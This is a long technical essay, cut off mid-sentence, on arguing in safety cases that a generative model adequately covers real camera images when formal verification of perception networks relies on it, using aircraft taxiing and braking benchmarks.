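# Arguing that a generative model is adequate in safety cases for machine-learning perception

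## Why a certificate over generated images needs a second argument

A perception network is a neural network that turns camera images or other sensor data into an estimate, such as the distance to a lane marking, or a detection, such as a box around a pedestrian. If a car or aircraft steers by such a network, a wrong output can kill someone, so the maker has to show beforehand that wrong outputs will be rare enough. Most of the evidence comes from testing. In the past decade, researchers have added formal verification, in which a program proves that a network satisfies a property for every input in a defined set. The resulting certificate covers infinitely many inputs, which testing cannot do.

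The value of the certificate then depends on the set of inputs it covers. The networks of ACAS Xu, a long-standing verification benchmark, issue turn advisories that keep aircraft from colliding. They take five numbers as input, so an engineer can write the set as five ranges. Images can't be specified this way, and verifiers have mostly fallen back on local robustness. They take one photograph, let every pixel change slightly, and prove that the output stays the same. This establishes very little about the next photograph. A safety engineer wants a proof over all images that show a stop sign, or a runway, but nobody can write that set down. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, observe that a definition would have to capture the position, shape and orientation of every possible stop sign at the level of pixels. Anyone who had such a definition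 could program the detector directly from it, without machine learning.

The usual workaround is to define the set of images with a second network, called a generator, which learns to produce sensor images from a low-dimensional input. Some of its inputs may describe the physical state, such as distance and heading. The others, called latent variables, represent variation in appearance, such as lighting or worn markings. If the inputs range over a box, the outputs form a mathematically exact set of images, even though no one specified it pixel by pixel. An engineer can then connect the generator's output to the perception network's input and give the verifier a single network with few inputs. *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) formalizes the task for one labelled image as proving that the classifier returns the right label for every variant of that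 image in a set parameterized by a generative model.

The construction is now routine. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes three benchmarks that use it. One joins a generator to a controller for a taxiing aircraft, with two state variables and two latent variables that each run from −0.8 to 0.8. Another joins a generator of sheared handwritten digits to a digit classifier. In the third, a generator draws the view from a car with a vehicle ahead at a given distance, and a second network estimates that distance from the image. None of the three specifications requires the generated images to be close to images from a real camera. That is reasonable for a competition between proof tools, but the certificate supports a claim about a real aircraft only if the generator is adequate, and the proof contains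 no evidence that it is.

### Safety cases and their notation

The safety case has to fill this gap. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (Safety-Critical Systems Club, 2021) defines an assurance case as "a reasoned and compelling argument", backed by evidence, that a system will do what it is meant to do in a stated use and setting. A safety case is an assurance case concerned with whether the system is acceptably safe. It consists of claims, arguments that connect broad claims to narrower ones, and evidence that supports the narrowest.

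Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) represents this as a diagram. Rectangles hold goals, which are the claims. Parallelograms hold strategies, which explain how a set of sub-goals supports the goal above them. Circles hold solutions, which are references to evidence such as a test report or a proof. Three other symbols sit at the side of the structure, and for a generator it matters a good deal whether the argument uses a plain goal or one of these three, and which one.

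An oval marked A holds an assumption, which the standard defines as an "intentionally unsubstantiated statement". The assumption applies to the whole argument beneath it and has no argument supporting it. An oval marked J holds a justification, which explains why the author chose a claim or strategy. It applies only to that claim or strategy and does not change the claim's meaning. A context element limits the scope of a claim. Suppose an author has a proof over generated runway images and wants to conclude that the network is accurate on real runways. Putting "the generator represents real images" in an assumption oval follows the notation but leaves the weakest step of the case without evidence. A justification that cites the generator's good reputation does not supply that evidence either. Adding "images produced by generator g" as context makes the claim true, but only of generated images.

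The statement should be a goal, drawn as a rectangle, with its own sub-goals and solutions. If the goal is still undeveloped, the author can mark it with GSN's hollow diamond, which at least makes the gap visible. SCSC also provides a small black square for attaching a separate confidence argument to the link between a piece of evidence and the claim it supports. A conditional certificate is weak at that link, because its proof may be correct and still fail to support the goal above it.

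*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) offers a safety-case template for perception in automated driving. It follows a suggestion by the computer scientist John Rushby that the internal steps of the argument should be deductive, and that inductive reasoning, such as generalizing from test results, should occur only at the leaves, where evidence directly supports claims. Each claim is a bound on a probability, and each strategy relates that bound mathematically to the bounds in the sub-claims. A conditional certificate fits this template well if the missing leaf is also stated as a probability bound.

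### The missing premise and the bound it gives

Let f be the perception network, g the generator, and Z the set of generator inputs over which the verifier has worked. The conditional certificate is then

(1) For every z in Z, f is correct on g(z).

For a classifier, "correct" means f outputs the class that z stands for. For a network that estimates a quantity, it means the estimate lies within a tolerance τ of the value in z.

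No real image occurs in (1). Let X be an image from the real camera, drawn according to the operational profile, which is the probability distribution of the inputs that the system meets in use. The profile presupposes an operational design domain (ODD), the conditions of place, weather, speed and so on for which the system was built. The adequacy claim is

(2) Except with probability at most ε, X lies within distance r of g(z) for some z in Z.

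Together (1) and (2) still yield nothing. They place the real image near a generated one, and (1) covers only the generated one. Nor does it help to set r to zero. A generator with two inputs and an output of 256 pixels traces at most a two-dimensional surface in a 256-dimensional space, and camera noise alone keeps practically every real image off that surface, so ε would be close to 1. The verifier has to prove something stronger:

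(1*) For every z in Z, f is correct on every image within distance r of g(z).

From (1*) and (2) it follows that

(3) The probability that f is wrong on X is at most ε.

If X lies within r of some g(z), then f is correct on X by (1*). So f can be wrong only when X lies farther than r from every generated image, which by (2) happens with probability at most ε.

In (1*), "correct" refers to the answer attached to z, whereas the safety case is about the true answer for X. Two images that differ in only a few pixels can have different true answers, for example when only one contains a distant pedestrian. Claim (2) must therefore require X to lie near some g(z) that depicts the same state of affairs. The car benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe tests one half of this requirement, since its specification requires the distance estimated from a generated image to match the distance requested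 from the generator. But the estimate comes from another learned network, so a proof shows that the two networks agree, not that either is right.

In practice, verification seldom proves the property over all of Z. When it doesn't, the bound grows by the probability that a real image lies near only the unproved part. That probability depends on the operational profile, because a tenth of the state space may account for a thousandth of the driving or half of it.

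For a network that outputs a number, there is a second route from (1) to real images. If a change of size r in the image can move the output by at most L times r, then an estimate within τ on the generated image is within τ + Lr on the real one. One can also compare outputs directly, by feeding f a real image and its generated counterpart and recording how far the two estimates differ. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar approach, training an image model so that its images produce the same control actions as the camera images would. This measure is attractive because it ignores differences that the network does not respond to, such as a difference in the sky. However, the evidence applies only to one version of one network, and retraining f invalidates it.

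Increasing the distance r can only lower the probability ε, but it makes (1*) harder to prove and, past some point, false. Also, ε is measured over images, while a safety target is set in terms of crashes. Errors in scattered single frames may do no harm where the same number in consecutive frames would. Salay and colleagues address this by defining hazardous patterns of misperception, such as missing a vehicle within 20 metres in at least 30% of the frames of a drive, and bounding the rate at which they occur. A result like (3) could be used in such an argument but could not replace it.

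Claim (2) has a close precursor. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, trained generators on pairs of images, one the altered version of the other, and asked what would make the learned set a fair stand-in for the real alterations. They concede that such a set "lacks the mathematical rigor" of sets defined by formula and so needs evaluation. Their "necessary subset" property holds for a pair if the learned set contains an image within a distance δ of the altered one. Measuring it involves searching the latent space for the closest match, and an imperfect search can only overestimate the true distance. They report errors of 0.11 for rotated, shifted and skewed digits, 0.005 for corrupted photographs and 0.006 for changes of lighting. Establishing ε requires the share of fresh real images whose closest match lies beyond r, rather than a summary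 figure of this kind, and supporting a small ε takes a great many images.

Claim (2) can never be a theorem. Proving it would require a definition of the set of real images, and we use a generator because we lack that definition. The adequacy claim therefore remains an inductive leaf, however good the verifier becomes.

### Coverage and realism

A generator can fail on coverage or on realism. Coverage is how much of what the real sensor will see lies in or near the set of images the generator can produce. Realism is the extent to which the images it produces could occur in reality. Only coverage appears in (2).

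Poor coverage leaves real failures outside the proof. If no latent value produces an image of a low sun over a wet runway, f may fail on every such image without changing the certificate or anything else in the verifier's output.

Poor realism also matters because the verifier searches all of Z and may find an error on an image that no camera would take. Xie and colleagues list this among the basic problems of the field, since counterexamples often fall outside the data distribution and are then of little value. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a milder assessment, in which an engineer can examine the counterexample and determine whether the tested model or the generative model failed. If the generative model failed, the counterexample may point to regions where it needs more training data. This is a fair point, but it applies only to failed proofs, which come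 with an image to examine, and not to gaps in coverage, which produce no image.

Poor realism can also block a proof altogether. Geng and colleagues argue that this happens in vision-based control when the image generator has latent variables. These variables have no physical meaning, so engineers set wide bounds on them, and the resulting image set is far larger than the one the real camera produces. Geng and colleagues instead use a model without latent variables that generates one image per physical state. On a simulated braking system and three standard control tasks, it gave intervals for the safety margin between 1.9 and 69 times narrower than a generator with latent variables did. But the model leaves out variation in lighting or wear at a given state, and the proof covers the control loop with the model in place of the camera. Where appearance varies for reasons outside the state,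 the tighter proof therefore covers fewer of the images a real camera could produce. This loss is small in a simulator with fixed lighting, but it would not be small on an airfield.

A certificate is unsound if the image set leaves out images it should cover. Extra images do not by themselves make it unsound, because a proof over a larger set also holds for the smaller set inside it, as long as the answers attached to the images are right. A project that can't both ensure coverage and exclude extra images should therefore prioritize coverage.

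Standard measures exist for both, but it is unclear whether to trust them. *Position* (Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2025) tested six pairs of metrics, each with one for realism and one for coverage, on artificial distributions simple enough for the right answer to be known. Every metric failed a large number of the checks. *CADMA* (2026), which proposes a newer coverage measure, starts from a definition of recall that is almost claim (2) with r at zero, the probability that a real sample lies in the support of the generated distribution. In practice, the older metrics draw a sphere around each real or generated sample and count which real samples have a neighbour. A few generated samples can then make many real ones look covered. In one experiment, the generated samples moved step by step from six of seven clusters into the seventh. True coverage fell towards one seventh, but several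 established metrics stayed high. The new measure lets each generated sample count as covering only one real sample. Its average error over four such settings was 0.027, against 0.209 for the widely used Coverage metric.

This correction matters less for a certificate, because a proof over every z in Z treats common and rare latent values alike. A single generated image within r of the real one is enough, however rarely the generator would draw it. The radius is a problem, though, because these metrics measure distance in the feature space of another pretrained network and set the radius from the spacing of the samples, whereas the verifier's r is a distance between images. A generator may therefore score high on such a metric even when some real images lie far outside anything the verifier has covered.

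### Digits and lane markings

The two assumptions have been explicit since at least 2019. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Fijalkow and Gupta (2019) wanted a notion of correctness for an image classifier that did not depend on a fixed test set. They composed the classifier with a generator for each class and called the classifier δ-correct if, when the generator is fed random noise, the classifier returns the right class with probability at least 1 − δ. They stated that this definition assumes that generative models produce a wide variety of images and that almost all of those images are realistic.

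They tested realism by asking five people to name each of 100 generated digits and grade its quality. The participants identified 96 correctly. All five called 63 of the digits near-perfect, and for another 26 the worst grade was "perturbed but clearly identifiable". They concluded that a classifier should reach at least .89 on the generator's images, and .96 to match human perception. The experiment is sensible, but its sample is small: 96 out of 100 is compatible with a true rate from about 90% to 98%. They ran no comparable test of variety, and pointed instead to the general success of the technique and to a website of generated faces.

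Fijalkow and Gupta's other results show why the generator's variety needed an argument. All eight classifiers scored above 99% on the ordinary test set. They scored between 97.8% and 99.6% on images from a generator trained on the standard digits, and between 92.8% and 97.7% on images from a generator whose training digits had also been rotated, sheared and shifted. A classifier's score thus depended on which variations the generator had learned. Fijalkow and Gupta also trained two generators by the same procedure on disjoint halves of a larger digit collection. Both gave much the same scores, from which they inferred that the choice of generator need not matter much if the generator is good. This inference is weaker than it looks, because anything missing from the whole collection is missing from both halves, so the two generators can agree while both fail to produce the same kinds of image.

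This early work estimated its probabilities by sampling because full verification was infeasible. In *Generate and Verify Semantically Meaningful Formal Analysis of Neural Network Perception Systems*, Serrano, Sylla and Warren (2020) used proof instead of sampling, and a measured quantity instead of digit classes. Their network estimates a car's distance to a lane marker from a front-camera image. Their generator, a decoder, produces the image from the distance d and the car's yaw angle. The property to prove is that, for every distance and angle in a cell of the state space, the network's estimate from the generated image is within 0.25 metres of d. Because the generator's inputs are physical quantities, a counterexample gives the car's distance and yaw angle, which an engineer can use without inspecting the image.

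They divided the state space into 400 cells and gave each to a solver. The solver proved the property in 218 cells (55%), found counterexamples in 56 (14%) and reached no result in 126 (32%). This took about eight and a half days of computing. In a second experiment, a latent variable controlled the width of a break in the painted line. With the tolerance relaxed to 0.5 metres, the solver proved the property in 37% of the cells and found counterexamples in 36%.

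Serrano and colleagues call the result correctness "modulo the learned decoder", which is a large qualification. The images were black and white, 16 by 16 pixels, cropped from a driving simulator. Reconstructions scored 0.823 on a structural similarity index on which 1 means identical. Serrano and colleagues mention metrics for realism and coverage but did not use them. The proof covers only the decoder's exact outputs, as in (1), and no neighbourhood around them. Even with a perfect decoder, the result would apply only to simulator images, and extending it to real roads would need separate evidence. The decoder and the distance network also learned from the same 10,000 images. If those images lack something, the network has not seen it in training and nothing ensures that the proof covers it. Xie and colleagues warn of this problem in a related setting, where a second network recognizes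 stop signs instead of generating images of them. They say the second network should learn from a different dataset than the network under test, and preferably have a different architecture.

### What the generator is doing in the argument

How much evidence a generator needs depends on its job, and safety cases can easily blur three jobs that deserve separate treatment.

The generative model may be a source of test data. Engineers sample images from it, run the network on them and count the errors to get an error rate, as in the digit study. The accuracy of that rate depends on the proportions in the sample. For this use, realism and the frequency of each condition matter as much as coverage. A generator that can draw fog but almost never does will give a misleading error rate. *CADMA* matches generated samples to real ones, which serves this use.

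The generator may be part of a verification tool that helps engineers find faults. A mediocre generator can be good enough for this, because when the solver returns a position where the lane network fails, someone can put a car there, take a photograph and see whether the failure is real. Anything the project stops doing because the tool found nothing needs more attention. If a clean run replaces a month of road tests, a defect in the generator can let a defect in the network go undetected.

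The generator may instead stand for an environmental assumption, a statement about the system's surroundings on which the safety argument relies and which needs its own justification. Any project that offers a conditional certificate as evidence of safety on real roads or runways uses its generator this way, even if only implicitly. The assumption is that the camera, within the ODD, will deliver images close to those in the certified set. In GSN, assumptions receive no support, so an environmental assumption should appear in a GSN diagram as a goal. Unlike a theorem, the assumption can stop being true. If an airport repaints its centrelines, a supplier changes the lens, or a fleet moves north before winter, ε changes even though no one has touched the network, the generator or the proof.

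## The aircraft taxiing certificate and its measure of generator coverage

The taxiing benchmark in the verification competition goes back to *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021), which proved two properties of a system that steers an aircraft along a runway from camera images. The paper also proposed a way to measure whether the generator covers the images it replaces, so the example is a useful test of how far such a measurement can support a claim that the generator is adequate.

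### From the wing camera to a four-input network

A camera on the aircraft's wing photographs the runway. From each image a perception network estimates the crosstrack position p, the distance from the centreline in metres, and the heading error θ, the angle between the aircraft's heading and the runway in degrees. A control law then sets the steering angle once a second:

φ = −0.74 p̂ − 0.44 θ̂

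The hats mark estimates. The aircraft rolls at a constant speed v of 5 m/s and has a wheelbase L of 5 m. In each time step Δt of 0.05 s, its position changes by vΔt sin θ and its heading by (v/L)Δt tan φ. The generator supplies the step from the aircraft's state to the image, the only step in this loop without a formula.

Katz and colleagues collected 10,000 images along a 200-metre stretch of runway in the flight simulator X-Plane. They reduced each image from 200 by 360 pixels in colour to 8 by 16 in greyscale, or from 216,000 numbers to 128. The perception network also takes these smaller images as input, so the reduction is part of the system under test as well as the proof.

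Katz and colleagues trained a generative adversarial network (GAN) on these images, in which a generator learns to produce images that a second network can't tell from the training images. The generator was conditional, meaning that it took p and θ as inputs and produced the view from that state. It also took two latent variables, which cover differences such as how far along the runway the aircraft is. This first generator was convolutional and too large to verify easily, so they trained a smaller, fully connected network to reproduce its output, which is known as distillation. The certificate therefore concerns the small network's images, and evidence that the large network is good would not be enough.

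They then connected the small generator to the perception network. The combined network has eight layers and four inputs (p, θ and the two latent variables), and its output determines the steering angle. They divided the state space, from −11 to 11 m and from −30° to 30°, into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells, each about 0.17 m by 0.47°. For each cell, a verifier bounded the steering angle over all states in the cell and all permitted latent values. The equations of motion turn these bounds into a box of possible next states, and every cell that the box touches counts as a possible successor. The resulting graph includes every transition the system can make, and possibly some it can't. The latent variables may take new values at every step, so the proof covers any sequence of images the generator can produce.

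The first property is that the aircraft stays on the runway, which means within 10 m of the centreline. This can't hold from every cell, because an aircraft 9.9 m out and pointing 30° outwards moves another 0.125 m out in the first time step, whatever the steering command. The result is therefore a map of safe and potentially unsafe cells, which Katz (2023) shows in her thesis defence, *Safe Machine Learning-Based Perception via Closed-Loop Analysis*. A cell is safe if no chain of successors from it leads off the runway, and potentially unsafe otherwise.

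The second property is that the controller steers the aircraft towards the centreline. Katz and colleagues started from all cells within 10 m of the centreline and 10° of the right heading, and computed the reachable cells step by step until the set stopped changing, which happened within 16 seconds. The final set lies near the centreline. Every successor of a cell in this set is also in the set, so the aircraft never leaves it as long as its images come from the generator. This guarantee has no time limit, but the training images come from 200 m of runway, which the aircraft crosses in 40 seconds.

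### Recall as a search over the generator's inputs

To check the generator, Katz and colleagues asked how well it could reproduce known images. For a reference image x, they searched the generator's inputs for the closest match:

d(x) = min ‖g(z) − x‖ over all z in Z

Recall at distance r is the share of reference images with d(x) ≤ r. Katz plots recall against r, the permitted deviation, for two versions of the generator, and the better version's curve rises at smaller r.

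This measure is much closer to the adequacy claim than the standard coverage metrics are, because d(x) is a distance between images. If the reference images are a fair sample of what the camera will see, one minus the recall at r estimates ε for that r.

The adequacy claim also requires the match to depict the same state. The search should therefore keep the position and heading at their recorded values and vary only the latent variables. Otherwise it might match an image taken 3 m from the centreline with one generated for 4 m.

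Katz and colleagues also trained the small network directly as a GAN, without the larger network as its teacher, but rejected this version. It had mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces much the same image whatever its latent variables are. The measure was useful here because mode collapse leaves many reference images without a close match, which lowers recall. Inspecting samples one at a time may miss the problem, since each image can look convincing on its own.

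Mode collapse also makes a proof easier, because the verifier has less variation to handle. A team that chose between generators by counting the cells it could prove safe would tend to pick the collapsed one. This alone is a good reason to require a coverage measurement with every conditional certificate.

### Recall as safety evidence

The recall figure for the taxiing generator comes from its training images. Katz describes the last step of the method as validation "using a recall metric on the training data". A generator can match its training images by memorizing them, so this figure does not estimate recall on new images.

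A later paper, *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), retrained the large convolutional GAN on about 80% of the 10,000 images and tested it on 1,002 held-out images. The root-mean-square pixel error was 0.0414 on a scale from 0 to 1. The released small generator, whose teacher had trained on all 10,000 images, scored 0.0407 on the same test images. Including the test images in training seems to have made little difference, at least for 128-pixel views of one stretch of runway. But both figures are averages, computed with the latent variables set to the centre of their range, and ε depends on the worst images.

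Fresh images would also allow a confidence bound on ε. If all 1,002 were an independent sample from the operational profile and lay within r of a suitable generated image, ε would be below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. The controller reads about 40 images over the 200-metre stretch, so the chance of at least one uncovered image could be as high as 12%. One such image would not necessarily send the aircraft off the runway, but a thousand images are clearly too few for the failure rates that interest an aviation authority.

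A larger problem is that Katz and colleagues have a proof of the form (1) and evidence of the form (2), but the argument requires (1*). Even perfect recall on fresh images, at any r above zero, would not extend the certificate to those images.

Katz and colleagues reduced the range of the latent variables to ±0.8 after artefacts appeared in some generated images. This was a reasonable way to improve realism, but a smaller range can exclude the generated image closest to some real image, and it also makes the proof easier. A safety case should therefore compute recall over exactly the range that the verifier used, and give a reason for any reduction other than the proof's success.

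All the reference images came from X-Plane, so recall compares the generator with the simulator. The safety case needs a separate argument comparing the simulator with a real wing camera. The reduction to 8 by 16 grey pixels may help, because many differences between a rendered runway and a real one disappear at that resolution. Measuring whether enough of them disappear would take photographs from a real aircraft with recorded positions and headings. With those photographs, recall could also be calculated directly against the real camera. The simulator's main advantage is that it can supply rare conditions that a test flight doesn't meet.

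### Closing the distance gap

The previous section's limit on how fast a network's output can change is called a Lipschitz bound, and it gives one way to get from (1) to (1*). The following example uses the taxiing system's control law and grid, but the two sensitivities are invented for illustration.

Measure the distance between images as the Euclidean distance over 128 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, and set r to 0.5. This is a plausible size, because the root-mean-square error of 0.0407 corresponds to a distance of 0.0407 × √128, or about 0.46. Suppose someone has proved that, within this distance of any generated image, the position estimate changes by at most 2 m per unit of distance and the heading estimate by at most 4° per unit. An image within 0.5 of a generated one can then shift the estimates by at most 1 m and 2°. By the control law, the steering angle shifts by at most

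0.74 × 1 + 0.44 × 2 = 1.62°

The engineer widens every cell's steering interval by 1.62° on each side and repeats the reachability analysis. If both properties still hold, they hold for every image within 0.5 of the generated set, and recall at 0.5 on fresh images becomes relevant evidence.

The properties may well fail. Because v/L is 1 per second and the controller holds each command for a second, an extra 1.62° of steering turns the aircraft by roughly another 1.6° before the next command. This is about three and a half grid cells, and the analysis has to allow for it at every decision. Reducing r to 0.1 would cut the widening to 0.32°, but fewer real images would lie within that distance. The result also depends on how tight the Lipschitz bound is. The easiest method multiplies the bounds for each layer and can give values many times too large. With sensitivities ten times those above,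 the position estimate could be off by 10 m, half the width of the runway, which is too much for a useful proof.

The verifier could instead treat the difference from the generated image as 128 additional inputs. This avoids the loose global bound but gives up much of the benefit of having only four inputs. Other work on taxiing drops the generator and derives the conditions that the estimates must satisfy.

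In *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) assume from the start that every image the camera can produce lies within a fixed distance of one that the generator can produce for the same state. They then supply the step missing from the taxiing certificate with a proof, by induction over time steps, that a reachability analysis that admits every image within that distance contains every state the real system can reach.

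Their evidence for the assumption is weaker than the theorem requires. On a separate test set, they searched for the latent values that best reproduced each image and reported the average squared error, which fell as the number of latent variables rose from 2 to 64. An average can't show that every image falls within the bound. The largest error, or the share of images beyond the chosen distance, would have been more informative.

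The word "semi-probabilistic" in their title refers to the starting state, not the images. They sample 2,000 starting states, verify each for all latent values, and subtract about 0.03 from the share that pass, which gives a lower bound on the true share with 95% confidence. Even if every sampled state passes, the bound is only about 97%, and it still depends on the assumption about images. They also did one test outside the simulator, fine-tuning a generator on 400 hand-labelled images from a tenth-scale car in a miniature city.

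### Better proofs over the same kind of generator

Other researchers have concentrated on the proof. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) found two reasons the original taxiing analysis was loose. It bounded the steering angle over a whole cell, which discarded the connection between the aircraft's position in the cell and its steering. It also rounded the result up to whole cells after each step, which added more states that the aircraft can't reach. Cai and colleagues preserved the connection by analysing perception, control and motion together, and they rounded less often by treating two steps as one larger network.

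In their rerun of the original method, the reachable set converged to 661 cells after 22 seconds, rather than 16. Their two-step method ended with 240 cells after 26 seconds. The difference can decide whether a proof succeeds. When they doubled the width and height of the cells, only the two-step method showed that the aircraft stays on the runway.

Cai and colleagues acknowledge that "safety of the cGAN [conditional GAN] does not guarantee safety in the real world". Their improvement does help indirectly, because a tighter analysis leaves a margin that a project could use to widen the steering intervals, as in the example above. None of the later taxiing proofs does this, so the extra precision has produced a smaller set around the centreline rather than covering a larger set of images.

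Cai and colleagues' second system uses images of 32 by 32 pixels to brake a car before it hits a stopped vehicle. They divided the range of distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. Simulation found failures in 3,463 cells, the verifier proved 2,669 safe, and 3,868 remained inconclusive. They also slowed the controller from 20 decisions a second to 5, which increased the number of unsafe cells found in simulation by 4.4% but reduced the inconclusive share from 38.7% to 3.5%. The slower controller brakes slightly worse but is far easier to verify, so the share of cells a team can prove safe is a poor guide to which design is safer.

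The latent range in this example deserves more scrutiny than the cell counts, because the proof covers only a tiny part of the variation that the generator could express. The proof allows four latent variables to vary by ±0.01. According to the network descriptions in the 2024 version of *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, these variables follow a standard normal distribution, whose values mostly lie between −2 and 2. The chance that one such variable falls within ±0.01 is about 0.8%, and the chance that all four do is about four in a billion.

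If the latent variables hardly affect the images, the narrow range excludes very little, but the generator also produces little variation and the certificate covers close to one image per distance. Computing recall over the ±0.01 range would show how many camera images the generated images can match. A reader told only that the proof holds "for all latent values" would have no reason to ask for this calculation.

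### Removing the latent variables

If the proof effectively covers one image per state, it may be better to build a generator that produces one image per state. Geng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) built such a generator in *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*, the first version of the latent-free work described in the previous section. They then tried to measure the remaining error without comparing images.

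The procedure runs the system twice from the same state, once with images from the simulated camera and once with images from the model, and records the largest distance between the two trajectories over 20 steps. It repeats this from many random starts, then uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, to turn the distances into a bound. For k starts and a permitted failure probability α, the bound is the distance at position (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, when the distances are sorted from smallest to largest. For a new start from the same distribution, the two trajectories will stay within that distance of each other with probability at least 1 − α. Enlarging the reachable set by this amount extends the guarantee from the model to the camera.

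With α at 5%, the bound was 0.093 for CartPole, a standard task of balancing a pole on a cart, against 1.472 for a GAN with latent variables. Even with the smaller bound, the enlargement cut the share of starting cells the verifier could certify, among those from which the system in fact succeeded, from 85% to 13%. The share fell only from 96% to 94% for a car climbing out of a valley, and from 93% to 65% for a pendulum. Small errors grow quickly in CartPole, so a bound on the whole trajectory has to allow a wide margin.

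Unlike recall, this approach needs no Lipschitz bound. But a failure rate of 5% is far too high for an aircraft, and lowering it takes many more runs. The formula yields a finite bound only if k + 1 is at least 1/α, so a rate of one in a million needs about a million trajectories with the camera in the loop. The probability is also averaged over all starting states, so the permitted failures could all come from one small region of the state space. The distribution of appearances must also stay the same, which is easy in these benchmarks because the "real" camera is a renderer.

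In the later version, Geng and colleagues dropped the conformal step and left the transfer to the real system for future work. They also expect difficulty with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

### Latent variables with physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues kept the latent variables but gave them physical meaning. Their "stochastic world model" is a small image generator that takes the state and a few measurable conditions as input. In the colour version of the braking task, the only latent variable is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. They rendered 240 drives in the CARLA driving simulator, each with its own sun altitude, and recorded that altitude with every frame. The model learned to reproduce each frame from the car's state and the altitude, without a discriminator or random noise. The altitude adjusts the brightness and contrast of the image and of the last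 layer before it, while the state determines the geometry.

They tested their models and the earlier GANs on held-out frames. For the braking task, they held out whole drives, so no test frame came from a drive used in training.

| Task | Generator | Parameters | Pixel error | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Large convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Small distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
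| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.1862 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.1667 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN | 3.86 million | 0.1908 | 0.489 |
| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.1181 | 0.823 |

The world models do better in every case, although the braking comparison is not quite even. The colour world model received each frame's true sun altitude, while the GANs' latent variables were set to the centre of their range. A recall search would instead have looked for the GANs' best match. The GANs' training images are also unpublished and may have come from somewhat different scenes. These reservations apply less to the taxiing images, where the gain is smaller but still clear.

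Akinwande and colleagues ran their verifier on braking rather than repeating the taxiing proof with the better generator. On the grey benchmark with the old GAN, it settled every cell, finding 6,536 safe and 3,464 unsafe, using 1,043 GPU-hours. Most of the unsafe cells are due more to physics than to perception, since a car at 30 m/s needs about 57 m to stop under full braking. With the colour world model, the verifier proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498 within 550 GPU-hours. Of the remaining 1,825 cells, it had not yet analysed 1,822.

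The complete result is therefore for the generator with the lowest structural similarity in the table, with latent variables confined to ±0.01. The proof for the more faithful generator is less complete. If both results appeared in a safety case as percentages of the state space settled, the grey generator's result would look stronger, even though it is weaker evidence about a real camera.

Perception networks involve a similar trade-off, between accuracy and ease of verification. In ten GPU-hours, the verifier proved 120 cells safe with a small convolutional network and only 10 with a large attention-based one. The large network's distance estimates had an average error of 0.17 m, against 0.38 m for the small one. The colour result uses a convolutional network, so a manufacturer that preferred the more accurate attention-based design could not rely on that result.

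For the adequacy claim, the physical latent variable matters more than the gain in fidelity, because a reviewer can compare its range with the ODD. If the range is "the sun is between 0° and 90° above the horizon", the reviewer can see at once that it excludes night, and can ask whether the vehicle will drive at night. The range "both latent variables lie between −0.8 and 0.8" describes only one trained network, and nobody can compare it with a description of an airfield or a road.

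The claim also becomes easier to check. With a GAN, the tester has to search for the latent values that best match an image, and a poor match may be due to the search rather than the generator. With a recorded sun altitude, the tester enters the known value and compares the two images. Sorting the errors by altitude might then show that the generator is accurate at noon and poor in the last ten degrees before sunset. An average over all frames would hide this if few of them had a low sun. The tester can also collect images in the weak range, which isn't possible with a GAN because nobody can arrange to photograph a road at a chosen latent value.

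A latent variable's physical meaning can justify a less conservative proof. Akinwande and colleagues let the latent variable change freely at every step, so their analysis covers cases where the sun jumps from the horizon to the zenith in a twentieth of a second. Because the analysis lasts only 12 seconds, an engineer could reasonably hold the sun's altitude constant and prove more cells safe. An engineer would have no comparable reason to hold a GAN's noise constant, because nobody knows what the noise represents.

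But naming only the sun's altitude leaves out other conditions, such as the sun's direction, clouds, rain, a wet road or dirt on the lens. The training frames come from a single simulated town, and the perception network learned from the same frames as the generator, as in the lane-marking study. Some of the omitted variation remains as error between the generated image and the true one. In the colour task that error is 0.1181 per pixel value, nearly three times the figure for the small taxiing generator. Over 3,072 pixel values this is a distance of about 6.5, so a proof of the form (1*) would have to cover a neighbourhood of roughly that size around each generated image. Akinwande and colleagues proved their results only for the generated images. They accept that no formal guarantee connects the model to the camera it replaces, and they propose training on real camera data as a next step.

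## Proofs that assume less about images

If nobody can show that a generator covers the images a real camera will deliver, it may be better to leave the generator out of the proof. The argument needs claim (2) only because its proof starts from a set of images. The controller of a taxiing aircraft receives only two numbers, the estimated distance from the centreline and the estimated heading, and a proof that starts from those numbers does not need claim (2). Such a proof can also leave the camera and the network at full size, whereas the generator-based taxiing proof had to reduce each image to 128 pixels.

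This is a serious objection, and researchers have followed it up in several ways. Each approach still needs some link between the estimates and the real world.

### Which estimates keep the aircraft safe

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, studied TaxiNet, a 24-layer network from an experimental Boeing taxiing system. They consider the camera, the network and the changing light difficult or even impossible to model precisely, so they assume nothing about them. In their model, the network may output any estimate, however wrong, at any time.

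The proof uses assume-guarantee reasoning. Let M₁ be the controller and the aircraft's motion, M₂ the camera and the network, P the safety property, and A a condition on the estimates. Then

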